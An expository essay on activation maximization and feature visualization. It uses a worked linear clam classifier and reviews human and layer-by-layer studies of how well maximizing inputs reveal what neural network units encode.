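# What the maximizing input of a learned representation reveals about what it encodes

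## Maximizing inputs and typical inputs

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into numbers. One way to find out what one of those numbers represents is to search for the input that makes it as large as possible. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) proposed this for neurons deep inside a network in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They reasoned that the pattern that activates a neuron most is a good first approximation of what the neuron does. The technique is now called activation maximization or feature visualization.

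The inputs that such a search returns are often strange. OpenCLIP, a freely available network, scores how well an image matches a caption on a scale from −1 to 1. Photographs of an Irish water spaniel score well against the caption "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) found a white square with scattered coloured dots that scores higher, though nobody would recognize a dog in it. Across 1,000 classes of object, their dotted squares averaged 0.331 against the right caption, compared with 0.267 for photographs of the object and 0.176 for a blank white square. The position and colour of the dots matter, since squares with the same number of random dots averaged only 0.138.

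Two very different images both produce a high value of the same number. The photograph is the kind of input the network's developers had in mind, but the dotted square produces a higher value. Which image shows what the number encodes?

### The terms

A representation, in the broad sense used here, is any number that a trained system computes from an input. One example is OpenCLIP's score for how well a caption matches an image. Another is the activation of a unit, which is a single neuron or channel in a network (a channel applies the same filter at every position of an image). A unit might have an activation of 6 for a picture that contains a curved edge and 0 for a picture of clear sky.

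A class score is the number that a classifier computes for one of its categories, such as "goldfish". Most classifiers then convert the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax. An input can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of other classes. If two classes score 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73%. If the second score falls to −3, that probability rises to 99%, although the first score has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) therefore maximized the score before the softmax in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

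A reward model is a network that developers train on human preferences to score responses. They then use its scores as a target when training other models. Suppose people compare two answers to "How long should I boil an egg?" and prefer the one that gives separate times for soft and hard yolks. Training pushes that answer's score above the other's, for example to 2.1 against 0.4.

The maximizing input of a representation, or its argmax, is the input within a stated search space that gives the representation its highest value. The search space is part of the definition because it can determine whether a maximum exists. For example, a unit that adds up pixel brightnesses has no maximum if brightness is unlimited, but has one if every brightness must lie between 0 and 1. A typical activating input is an ordinary input, of the kind the system was built to handle, that clearly activates the representation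 but need not activate it the most. Any decent spaniel photograph is a typical activating input for the spaniel caption, while the dotted square is one search's best candidate for the maximizing input.

An adversarial example is an input altered or built to make a model's output differ from what people would judge correct. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of a school bus photograph that a network labels "ostrich" after a slight change. Some adversarial examples don't start from a photograph. A fooling image is one that is meaningless to people but that a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes television static that a network labeled a motorcycle with over 99% confidence.

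A prior is a constraint or penalty that keeps a search near realistic inputs. A simple prior for images lowers the score for every abrupt jump between neighbouring pixels, because photographs have fewer such jumps than static.

Optimization with language models often changes a whole probability distribution over responses, so researchers measure the change with the KL divergence, in nats, rather than with pixel distances. If a model answers "yes" and "no" with equal probability, and after further training answers "yes" 90% of the time, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If training had changed nothing, the divergence would be 0.

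### Gradient ascent on the input

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it computes, without changing the data. In gradient ascent on the input, the researcher freezes the weights and adjusts the input instead.

The search begins with something neutral, usually random noise, though Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros. The network computes the chosen representation, a(x), for this starting image x. Backpropagation, the procedure that training also relies on, then works out the derivative of a with respect to every colour value in the image, which is the rate at which a would rise if that one value went up a little. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and a single backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives together. Each value then takes a small step in the direction that raises a:

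x_new = x + ε · ∂a/∂x

Here ε is the step size. If a red value is 0.50 with a derivative of +0.8, and ε is 0.1, the value moves to 0.58. A neighbour at 0.50 with a derivative of −0.3 moves to 0.47. The network then computes a for the altered image, the derivatives change slightly, and the cycle repeats until a passes some threshold or the process reaches its step limit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, ran 2,560 steps for most of their images. Erhan and colleagues also rescaled the image after each step to the average magnitude of real examples, so that the search could not increase a just by inflating every value at once.

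The recipe works on any network that has derivatives. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applied it to three convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, and to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. A search can also work without derivatives, but it needs many tries. The search that produced the dotted squares changed one colour value at a time at random, kept the change only if the score rose, and tried 50,000 changes for each target.

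### Three places to look

The most cautious way to find a strongly activating input is to search a dataset. Every candidate is a real image, and the researcher can inspect weak and moderate activations as well as strong ones. But real images contain many things at once. If a unit activates for a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone does not show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch, as Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey. Researchers customarily inspect a unit's top nine images, which may show only one of several kinds of thing that activate it. The dataset may also lack the image needed to determine what the unit responds to.

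Synthesizing an input with no restriction beyond the legal range of pixel values removes that dependence on what happened to be photographed together. Olah and colleagues argue that optimization separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the causes. If branches don't increase the unit's activation, the optimization doesn't favour adding them. But an unrestricted search mostly produces unrecognizable, fine-grained noise that strongly activates the unit. This is partly because layers that skip across the image in strides, or pool neighbouring values, create checkerboard patterns in the derivatives, which the search copies into the image.

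The compromise is to synthesize the image under a prior, so that the search maximizes a(x) − R(x) instead of a(x), where the penalty R(x) grows as the image becomes less realistic. R may measure the differences between neighbouring pixels or the overall intensity of the image. Some researchers blur or jitter the image between steps, which has a similar effect. A learned prior is stronger still. It uses a second network, trained to generate realistic images from a short code, and the search adjusts only the code. The results can look almost like photographs.

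The drawback of that realism is that the answer now depends on R as well as on a. In brain research, Bladon and Bent (2026) note in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* that when a search through an image-generating network returns a face, the face may reflect the generator's skill at faces and be weak evidence about the brain area under study. Olah and colleagues put all three approaches on one scale, with free synthesis at one end, the dataset at the other and priors in between. Moving towards the dataset makes the images more realistic but also brings back misleading correlations, such as branches appearing with birds.

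### Why a search rarely finds the true maximum

Gradient ascent only moves uphill, so if the representation has several peaks, it stops at a local maximum near its starting point, with no indication of whether a higher peak exists. The dotted squares suggest that the peaks can lie far apart. Gupta and colleagues gradually blended each square into a photograph of its target and tracked the score. It often fell sharply in the middle and recovered only as the photograph came to dominate the blend. A dip along one straight line does not rule out a less direct path where the score stays high, but it does show that the square is not just a faint version of the photograph.

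The usual check is to repeat the search from different random noise, and the results vary. Erhan and colleagues tried nine starting points per unit in small networks they had trained on handwritten digits or tiny patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, but they could not tell whether they had been lucky or whether such units really have a single dominant maximum. Results are less uniform in larger networks, where a search may not even reach a local maximum. Olah and colleagues found that the activation kept increasing as they multiplied the number of steps, with no sign of converging.

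A better algorithm is also unlikely to make the search reliable in general. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) notes that maximizing the output of a trained ReLU network is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as networks grow. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that even with one hidden layer and one output, checking that the output never exceeds a given threshold is coNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard for proving that no counterexample exists. These are worst-case results, and exact solvers do handle some networks. For a large image or language model, though, "the maximizing input" in practice means the best input that a particular search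 found. Even if that input is a recognizable picture, a stranger one might score higher.

### Three things a maximum might show

A search for an image that maximizes a classifier's "zebra" score might produce black and white stripes from edge to edge, with no legs, head or grass. A researcher could draw three conclusions from this image, and some could be true while others are false.

One kind of conclusion is about which changes raise the score, such as more stripes or sharper contrast. A maximizing input supports this kind best, because the search kept only changes that raised the score or followed derivatives that predicted a rise. But the evidence covers only the region that the search passed through. Dots that raise the score on a clean background have little effect on a crowded one. When Gupta and colleagues started from random coloured noise instead of a white square, the same trial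 and error raised OpenCLIP's average score only from 0.156 to 0.165.

A maximizing input can look unlike the ordinary inputs that score highly. The striped image has no animal in it, while real zebra photographs do. A search needs only the features that distinguish a class and can leave out everything else typical of it. In Nguyen and colleagues' 2014 experiments, the image that scored as a baseball had little more than red stitching on white. The difference also appears inside the network. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) compared the activations that class visualizations and photographs produce in each layer of the image classifier Inception-V1. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a class visualization were about as similar to those for photographs of that class as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity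 rose only in the last third.

Researchers usually want to know which property the representation tracks, meaning the property of ordinary inputs that makes the score rise and fall. A maximizing input is faithful if it shows this property. The striped image would be faithful if stripes separate high-scoring photographs from low-scoring ones, even if it looks little like a zebra. It would be unfaithful if the score on real photographs depended mainly on the animal's outline, and stripes raised the score only in images no camera would take.

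An unnatural appearance therefore does not determine whether a maximizing input reveals what a representation encodes. Bladon and Bent searched for images that maximize the response that TRIBE v2, a model of the human brain, predicts for the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex that responds to faces. Their best image reached a predicted response of 0.34, about four times the 0.08 for the one face photograph they tried. It did not look like a portrait, but eyes, noses and jaw lines appeared from every random start, in varying arrangements. The published grid replaces one of the five results with the clearest face the method ever produced, so it makes the method look slightly better than it is. For a neighbouring area that responds to scenes and buildings, the same procedure produced parallel straight lines, which someone who did not already know what the area responds to would be unlikely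 to interpret as "places".

Geirhos and colleagues ask how well someone can predict a function's value for a new input from only the inputs where it is highest and lowest and its values there. Guessing halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. The paper proves that, for neural networks in general, no rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for every network there is another with the same extremes on which the rule misses somewhere by at least half the range. Knowing that the network came from ordinary training does not provide a better guarantee. The proof does not establish how often training produces such a counterexample, so a maximizing input may still be a good guide in practice, but showing that it is requires evidence about ordinary inputs.

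Olah and colleagues give an example of such evidence. For one unit, the optimized image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimized more images, pushing them to differ from one another. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested fur texture instead. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The first image did show changes that raise the activation, but it suggested too narrow a property. A linear classifier is simple enough for all three questions to have exact answers, so it is the natural first case for testing when those answers coincide. Image networks, animal neurons, language models and reward models are then used to test whether the agreement holds where nobody can work out the answers by hand.

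## A linear classifier worked by hand

Suppose a biologist wants to tell two species of clam apart by the length and thickness of their shells. Both features are measured relative to the average clam of the first species, class 0, so that species has mean (0, 0). Clams of the second species, class 1, are on average 2 cm longer and have shells 0.2 cm thicker, so their mean is (2, 0.2). Within each species, length and thickness vary independently and follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, with variance 1 for length (a standard deviation of 1 cm) and 0.01 for thickness (0.1 cm). The species means therefore differ by two standard deviations in each feature, so the two features are equally informative.

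A linear score multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. For Gaussian classes that share a covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are the inverse covariance times the difference of the means. With independent features, this amounts to dividing each difference by the variance:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) = (2/1, 0.2/0.01) = (2, 20)

s(x) = 2x₁ + 20x₂

If the species are equally common, s(x) − 4 is the natural logarithm of the odds that a clam belongs to class 1. A rule that assigns every clam scoring above 4 to class 1 gets about 8% of clams wrong, and no other rule does better. A rule that used only length would get 16% wrong.

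The average class 0 clam scores 0 and the average class 1 clam scores 8. Length contributes 2 × 2 = 4 of those points and thickness contributes 20 × 0.2 = 4. Each feature also accounts for half of the variance in the score within each class. The score therefore tracks length and thickness equally on ordinary clams.

### The maximizing input

A linear score has no maximum on an unlimited plane, so the search needs a boundary. The class 1 mean lies about 2.01 from the class 0 mean, so a search limited to that distance from the class 0 mean can just reach a typical class 1 clam. But the score rises fastest in the direction of the weights, and moving that way reaches the boundary at (0.2, 2.0). This input scores about 40, five times the score of the class 1 mean.

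The maximizing input describes a clam whose length is close to the class 0 average and whose shell is 2 cm thicker than normal. Its shell thickness is 18 standard deviations from the class 1 mean, so neither species would ever produce it. Thickness contributes 99% of its score. Someone who saw only this clam would rightly conclude that thicker shells raise the score, but would wrongly conclude that length hardly matters. The maximizing input misrepresents the classifier even though the classifier is optimal and the search found the true maximum.

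The score is correct for this clam. The log odds are about 36, or more than 10¹⁵ to 1 in favour of class 1. Such a shell is extremely improbable in either species, but far more so in class 0. The score measures how much better one class fits than the other, so it can be high even when neither fits well.

### Why the search favours the feature that varies least

Each weight is a difference divided by a variance. Both differences equal two standard deviations, so each weight is 2 divided by the standard deviation, and thickness, which varies a tenth as much as length, gets ten times the weight. Among ordinary clams, the larger weight only offsets the smaller range. But the search can leave that range, and its boundary counts a centimetre of thickness the same as a centimetre of length, even though a centimetre is ten standard deviations of thickness and only one of length.

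The maximizing input depends on the units of measurement. If the biologist records thickness in millimetres, both features have a variance of 1, the class 1 mean is (2, 2) and the weights are (2, 2). The class 1 mean is now 2.83 from the class 0 mean, and it is the maximizing input within that distance. The classifier still makes the same decision about every clam. Statisticians avoid this dependence on units by using the Mahalanobis distance, which uses standard deviations as its units and accounts for correlations between features.

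Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied the same kind of two-Gaussian classifier with any number of features. They proved that its vulnerability to small, deliberate changes comes from the mismatch between ordinary distance and Mahalanobis distance. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to mislead it, reduces the mismatch. In their analysis it leaves the learned means alone but replaces the learned covariance with

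Σᵣ = ½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and λ shrinks as the permitted alterations grow. For the clams, λ = 10 changes the weights from (2, 20) to about (1.7, 1.5). The maximizing input moves to about (1.5, 1.3), which is closer to class 1, but its shell is still 11 standard deviations too thick. The price is accuracy, since the error rate on ordinary clams rises from 8% to 14%.

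### Adding a prior

The search can replace the hard boundary with a prior, the distribution of class 0 clams. It then multiplies the probability density of each clam by exp(b · s(x)) and rescales so that the total probability is 1. The number b sets how strongly the score counts, and b = 0 leaves the distribution unchanged.

The result follows from completing the square. The exponent of the Gaussian for length is −x₁²/2, and the reweighting adds 2bx₁:

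−x₁²/2 + 2bx₁ = −(x₁ − 2b)²/2 + 2b²

For thickness, the same step gives

−50x₂² + 20bx₂ = −50(x₂ − 0.2b)² + 2b²

The terms 2b² do not depend on x, so the rescaling removes them. This leaves two Gaussians with their old variances and new means, 2b and 0.2b. In general, the mean moves by bΣw. Because w contains the inverse of Σ, the Σ cancels and the shift is b(μ₁ − μ₀), which no longer favors the low-variance feature.

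For two Gaussians with the same variance, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their means, with distance measured in standard deviations. Each feature moves by 2b standard deviations and contributes 2b² nats, so the total for the two features is 4b² nats.

| b | New mean | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 0.2) | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | (4, 0.4) | 16 | 16 |
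| 5 | (10, 1) | 40 | 100 |

At b = 1 the reweighted distribution is exactly class 1, because s(x) − 4 is the logarithm of the ratio of the class 1 density to the class 0 density, and multiplying the class 0 density by that ratio gives the class 1 density. At b = 2 the mean is a clam 4 cm longer and 4 mm thicker than the class 0 average, which puts it two standard deviations beyond the class 1 mean in each feature. This clam is a caricature of class 1, similar to the exaggerated stimuli that some animals respond to more strongly than to the real thing. It exaggerates both differences between the classes in proportion, so it still shows what the score tracks.

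The reweighting is also the cheapest way to raise the average score. Write p₀ for the class 0 distribution, p_b for the reweighted one and q for any other distribution. Then

b · (average score under q) − KL(q from p₀) = 4b² − KL(q from p_b)

The right-hand side is largest when q equals p_b, so no distribution with the same KL divergence from class 0 has a higher average score than p_b. Shifting the whole class 0 distribution to centre on (0.2, 2.0) would give an average score of 40 at a KL divergence of 200 nats, while the reweighting reaches the same score at about 100 nats. Developers use a KL penalty of the same form when they train language models against a reward model.

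### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists meet the same problem when they train linear classifiers on brain recordings and then read the weights as a map of the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish two vectors that such maps confuse. A filter, w, is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data. A pattern, a, gives the strength with which that signal appears in each recording channel. For a single signal, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the score:

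a ∝ Σₓw = Cov(x, s)

where Σₓ is the covariance of all the data, with both classes mixed together. For an equal mixture of the two clam species, each extra point of score goes with an average of 0.25 cm more length and 0.025 cm more thickness. Eight points therefore correspond to (2, 0.2), the difference between the species. Gradient ascent measured in ordinary distance follows the filter, (2, 20), while the reweighted distribution moves along the pattern.

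The gap can be wider than it is for the clams, whose thickness at least differs between the species. Suppose one electrode records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). A search for the maximizing input would make half of its changes in a channel that contains no brain signal. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the classes differ only in channel 1, but noise correlates the two channels, and the best weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. Channel 2 gets the larger weight because it helps cancel the noise, which raises the correlation between score and class from 0.83 to 0.92. The pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only channel 1 differs between the classes.

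Statisticians call the heartbeat channel a suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) works through a similar two-feature Gaussian classifier and finds that the pattern gives the suppressor no importance. Permutation importance, which measures how much a model's performance drops when one feature's values are shuffled, does give it some. These results are compatible because the classifier depends on the heartbeat channel, so shuffling it hurts performance, even though the score doesn't rise and fall with the heartbeat. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that suppressors also distort common methods for explaining more complex models.

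To measure the size of the error, Haufe and colleagues simulated recordings from 64 channels in which they knew the true pattern. The weights of an ordinary logistic classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with that pattern. Penalties that favour small or sparse weights raised this to 0.76 at best, while patterns computed from the same classifiers reached 0.96 to 0.99. The researchers also analysed scalp recordings from a person resting with closed eyes. The filters varied sharply from one electrode to the next, while the patterns were smooth. A single source inside the brain fitted each pattern almost perfectly (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98) but fitted the filters poorly (0.27 to 0.56).

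### Fine detail in photographs

Neighbouring pixels, like neighbouring electrodes, usually have similar values, so photographs vary little at fine scales. Any image is a sum of ripples of different spatial frequencies, from broad bands of light and dark to pixel-sized checks. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) notes that in natural images a ripple's power, or variance, falls roughly with the square of its frequency. A ripple ten times finer therefore has a hundredth of the variance, the same ratio as for shell thickness and length. If both ripples separate two classes equally well, the best linear weight on the finer one is ten times larger, and a search limited by pixel distance changes the finer ripple ten times as much. Halving an image's resolution in both directions discards three quarters of its components, so fine ripples outnumber coarse ones, and many fine ripples added together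 look like noise.

This explanation holds only if fine detail carries information about the class, and there is evidence that it does. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) split small photographs into the directions in which pixels vary most and those in which they vary least, and trained a network on each part. The network trained on the high-variance part, with 90% of the pixel variance, reached 45% accuracy, while one trained on a low-variance part with only 20% of the pixel variance reached 55%.

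Searches on real classifiers produce roughly the expected spectrum. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and ran gradient ascent until a classifier gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. With a standard network, the images had about equal power at all frequencies. With adversarially trained networks, power fell with frequency, though less steeply than in photographs. The result for the standard network is weaker evidence than it looks, because random noise already has a flat spectrum and the search needed to change the noise only slightly.

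A better test is to examine only the changes a search makes. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) subtracted original photographs from versions altered to mislead a normally trained model. Compared with natural images, the differences were concentrated at high frequencies. But filtering high frequencies out of the input did not make a model robust, so fine detail is not the only weakness. The strides and pooling that leave checkerboards in the derivatives also favour fine noise, and the linear account doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

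For images, the equivalent of measuring thickness in millimetres is to rescale the frequencies so that all have equal energy, and to take gradient steps in those units. *Feature Visualization* recommends this and notes that it changes the path of a search but not the location of the optima. In the clam example, the highest score within 2.01 cm is still at (0.2, 2.0), but a search in rescaled units first moves towards the class 1 mean.

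### What fails in a nonlinear network

The clam score has the same slope everywhere, so one filter and one pattern describe it completely. In a network with several layers, the slope changes from input to input. Haufe and colleagues expect an exact formula for turning filters into patterns to exist only in very special nonlinear cases, but a researcher can still fit a model that predicts the inputs from the score. Covariance can also be 0 when two variables are related. For example, if a unit computes x² and x is distributed symmetrically around 0, the covariance between x and x² is 0, so the linear pattern is 0 even though the unit depends only on x.

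If a score is exactly the logarithm of the density ratio, reweighting with b = 1 turns class 0 into class 1 for distributions of any shape. But when b is above 1, the distribution may split into separate clusters instead of shifting as a whole. The average of these clusters resembles none of them, and the penalty need not be 4b².

A trained network's score is also only an estimate, and training constrains it only where there are data. The clam score was correct 18 standard deviations out because the Gaussian assumption also held there, but a network's score has no such guarantee. Reweighting by that score favours inputs with overestimated scores, and the effect is most severe when the errors have heavy tails.

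Some researchers apply the linear analysis inside the network, to the activations of one layer. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) compares the filter and the pattern as ways of finding the direction in a layer that corresponds to a concept. In its simulated activations, the filter turned away from the true direction as the noise rotated, but the pattern did not. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for language models trained to be less harmful. Rewards based on the difference between mean activations, read from a frozen copy of the model, produced less harmful models at equal usefulness than rewards from continually updated classifiers. The comparison varied the freezing as well as the direction, so it does not isolate the advantage of the pattern. Even with the correct direction, finding an image or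 sentence that moves the activations that way still takes a search through all the nonlinear layers below.

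## Feature visualization in image networks

Erhan and colleagues found recognizable patterns in small networks with almost no regularization. On large classifiers of photographs, the same search mostly returns fine-grained noise, and much of the research over the next eight years went into removing it. *Feature Visualization* (2017) includes a timeline of these attempts. In 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi penalized differences between neighbouring pixels, Nguyen and colleagues blurred the image between steps, and Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google shifted it at random. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues used a second network to generate the image. *Feature Visualization* itself combined random shifts with a better choice of coordinates for the search, and published a picture for every channel of GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1), a network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large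 labelled collection.

Many of the pictures are easy to recognize as fur, curves or balls, but each technique that makes them recognizable also adds something that doesn't come from the unit.

### What the devices add

A frequency penalty makes the image smoother. Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation) and blurring the image between steps both suppress real edges along with the noise. If a unit responds to the fine hairs in fur, a strong penalty could turn its picture into soft brown patches. Some researchers use filters that smooth flat areas and spare sharp edges, which helps slightly.

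Randomly transforming the image during optimization favors patterns that still activate the unit after small changin position, size and angle. Before each step, Olah and colleagues moved the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and moved it again by up to 8 pixels. A pixel-sized checkerboard may activate a unit only when it lines up with the network's strides, so a shift of one pixel can remove its effect, while an eye is still recognizable after the shift. The optimization therefore produces eyes rather than checkerboards, and the final image doesn't show the checkerboard even if the unit responds to it.

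The red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together in photographs. To decorrelate colour, Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and ran the search in colour coordinates that vary independently. They combined this with the rescaled frequencies described for the clam classifier. Changing coordinates does not move the peaks, but it can affect the result because the search stops before it converges. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their coordinates merely speed up the search or also steer it towards different peaks. Even without other regularization, the coordinates seemed to reduce the high-frequency patterns.

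A learned image prior adds the most to the image. The textures, lighting and whole objects may all come from the generator's training images.

Other additions come from how researchers produce and choose the pictures. Optimizing several images to differ from one another helped reveal the fur detector, but Olah and colleagues warn that this can also make unrelated features appear, such as eyes. Researchers who run several searches must also choose which result to show. In Bladon and Bent's work on the face area, the clearest face did not have the highest predicted response. They recommend choosing representative images by eye from a set of runs, which gives readers a more recognizable picture but also favours images that match what the researcher expected.

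### The argument for synthetic images

Olah and colleagues' main reason for using optimization, rather than finding real images in a dataset that activate the unit, is that it separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause, such as the branch under a bird. Optimization is also more flexible, because a researcher can use it to see how an image would have to change to activate a second unit as well, which a fixed collection of photographs may not show.

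They concede, however, that a dataset is better for distinguishing different kinds of object. One of their units responds to several kinds of ball, and optimization may not separate a soccer ball from a golf ball as clearly as photographs do. Another responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, and a single picture could easily fail to show that mixture.

The causal argument is testable. If synthetic images isolate causes, people who study them should predict a unit's behavior better than people who study photographs.

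### Tests with people

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units inside a network. Ten participants saw nine images that strongly activate a channel of Inception-V1 and nine that activate it least. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and were asked which one activates it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images, made by Olah and colleagues' method, and 92% of the time with photographs. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

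The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, who were 72% accurate with synthetic images and 91% accurate with photographs. Accuracy fell to about 65% and 73% when they saw only one strongly activating image. People who knew image networks well did no better than lay people. Olah and colleagues had singled out some channels as especially easy to interpret, but using those instead of random ones made no significant difference.

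Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues respond that natural inputs are the right test because interpretability is mainly about how units behave on them. That is reasonable if the goal is to predict behaviour, but it doesn't settle the causal argument. A participant who matches one bird on a branch to another gets the right answer whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch.

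A follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), addressed causes more directly. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues started with photographs that strongly activate a unit and made two copies of each. They covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each copy, placed where it reduced the activation most in one and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to a dog's head should choose the copy in which the head is visible.

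Fifty crowdworkers took part in each of five conditions. Those who saw synthetic images were right 67% of the time. Those who saw photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except at the most important patch scored between 66% and 67%. Those who saw no references still scored 60%, and always choosing the copy whose main object was uncovered would have scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowdworkers.

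The experiment does not support the claim that synthetic images convey causes better than photographs do, but the test is coarse. Only seven points separate the best condition from no help, which leaves little room for a difference between kinds of image, and a square of fixed size cannot always cover exactly the part that matters. Photographs also lost the clear lead they had in the earlier task, which fits the suspicion that some of that lead came from matching similar scenes.

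Both studies used Inception-V1. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first task on 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. With photographs as references, participants scored about 80%, with little difference between networks. Synthetic images were less helpful for every network. They were significantly more helpful for an adversarially trained network than for the standard version of the same design, which suggests that part of the problem comes from the networks rather than the search. But even for the adversarially trained network, photographs were far more helpful.

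In a slightly harder version of the task, the researchers kept the same reference images for two of the networks but replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of each unit's activations. Accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic reference images and also fell sharply with photographs. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than almost any other, and the researchers found no separate cluster of activations at the top that might explain the drop. So part of the problem is with extreme examples of any kind, since even the photographs that activated a unit most strongly gave people a poor idea of what activates it slightly less.

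Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet this way would take over 200,000 human responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore introduces an automatic measure, which correlates well with the human results.

### How a network processes its own visualizations

People might do badly with synthetic images simply because the images are hard to read. Geirhos and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison inside Inception-V1 avoids this problem because it involves no people. They visualized the units of the last layer because each is known to give the score of one class. They argued that if a visualization of the cat unit explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

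For each layer, the researchers measured similarity with a rank correlation, which is high when the layer's units rank in a similar order of activation for both images. They scaled the results so that 1 is the average similarity between photographs of the same class, such as two cats, and 0 is the average between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an airplane. Visualizations stayed near 0 until the last third of the layers, and other measures of similarity gave the same result.

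Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ harmlessly from photographs in low-level features such as edges and colours. They object that the mismatch continues into layers that Olah and colleagues describe as responding to parts of objects and complex concepts. They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how the network processes natural images.

The measurements more firmly support the narrower conclusion that the network processes a high-scoring visualization largely differently from a photograph. But the comparison covers every unit in a layer, and most photographs contain grass, sky, furniture and whole bodies that a visualization leaves out. A picture filled with cat fur could therefore differ from a cat photograph in most units and still show a property that raises the cat score in both. The check covers one network and one visualization method, and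 Geirhos and colleagues note that passing it would not prove a method reliable either.

They also showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualizations almost at will while barely affecting its accuracy on photographs.

### What a maximum can guarantee

The same paper's theorem about predicting a function from its extremes assumes that the search finds those extremes perfectly, which no real search does. In the theorem, every input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as pixel values, and the unit's output is also between 0 and 1. The user knows the extremes and may also know what type of function the unit computes.

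Geirhos and colleagues consider three levels of success: predicting the output exactly, predicting it to within a chosen error, and predicting only whether it is closer to its maximum or its minimum. No rule can guarantee any of these for neural networks in general. The same holds for networks trained to minimize their error on data, functions made of flat pieces (which include ReLU networks), monotonic functions (which never reverse direction), and convex functions (which curve only upwards). A rule can guarantee the third level if the user knows a low enough limit on how steeply the output can change. All three levels are possible for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input.

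It may seem surprising that a linear function of two inputs already fails. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

where a is some number between 0 and 1. The maximum is always at (1, 1), with a value of 1, and the minimum is always at (0, 0), with a value of 0. At (1, 0), however, the output is a, which could be 0.01 or 0.99. The extremes show that both inputs raise the output but not how much each one matters.

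Because the search on the clam classifier had a circular boundary, the highest point of a linear score lies exactly in the direction of its weights. Someone who knew that the clam score was linear could work out both weights from the clam at (0.2, 2.0) and its score, even though the clam looks misleading. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' broader conclusion that a maximum becomes informative when combined with strong knowledge about the function, which researchers rarely have for a unit deep inside a network.

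The theorem is a limited guide to practice because its bound on prediction error applies to the input where the prediction is furthest off, which need not resemble a photograph. In the theorem, the user also sees only one maximum and one minimum, whereas researchers often look at several optimized images alongside photographs from the dataset.

### Hypotheses and confirmation

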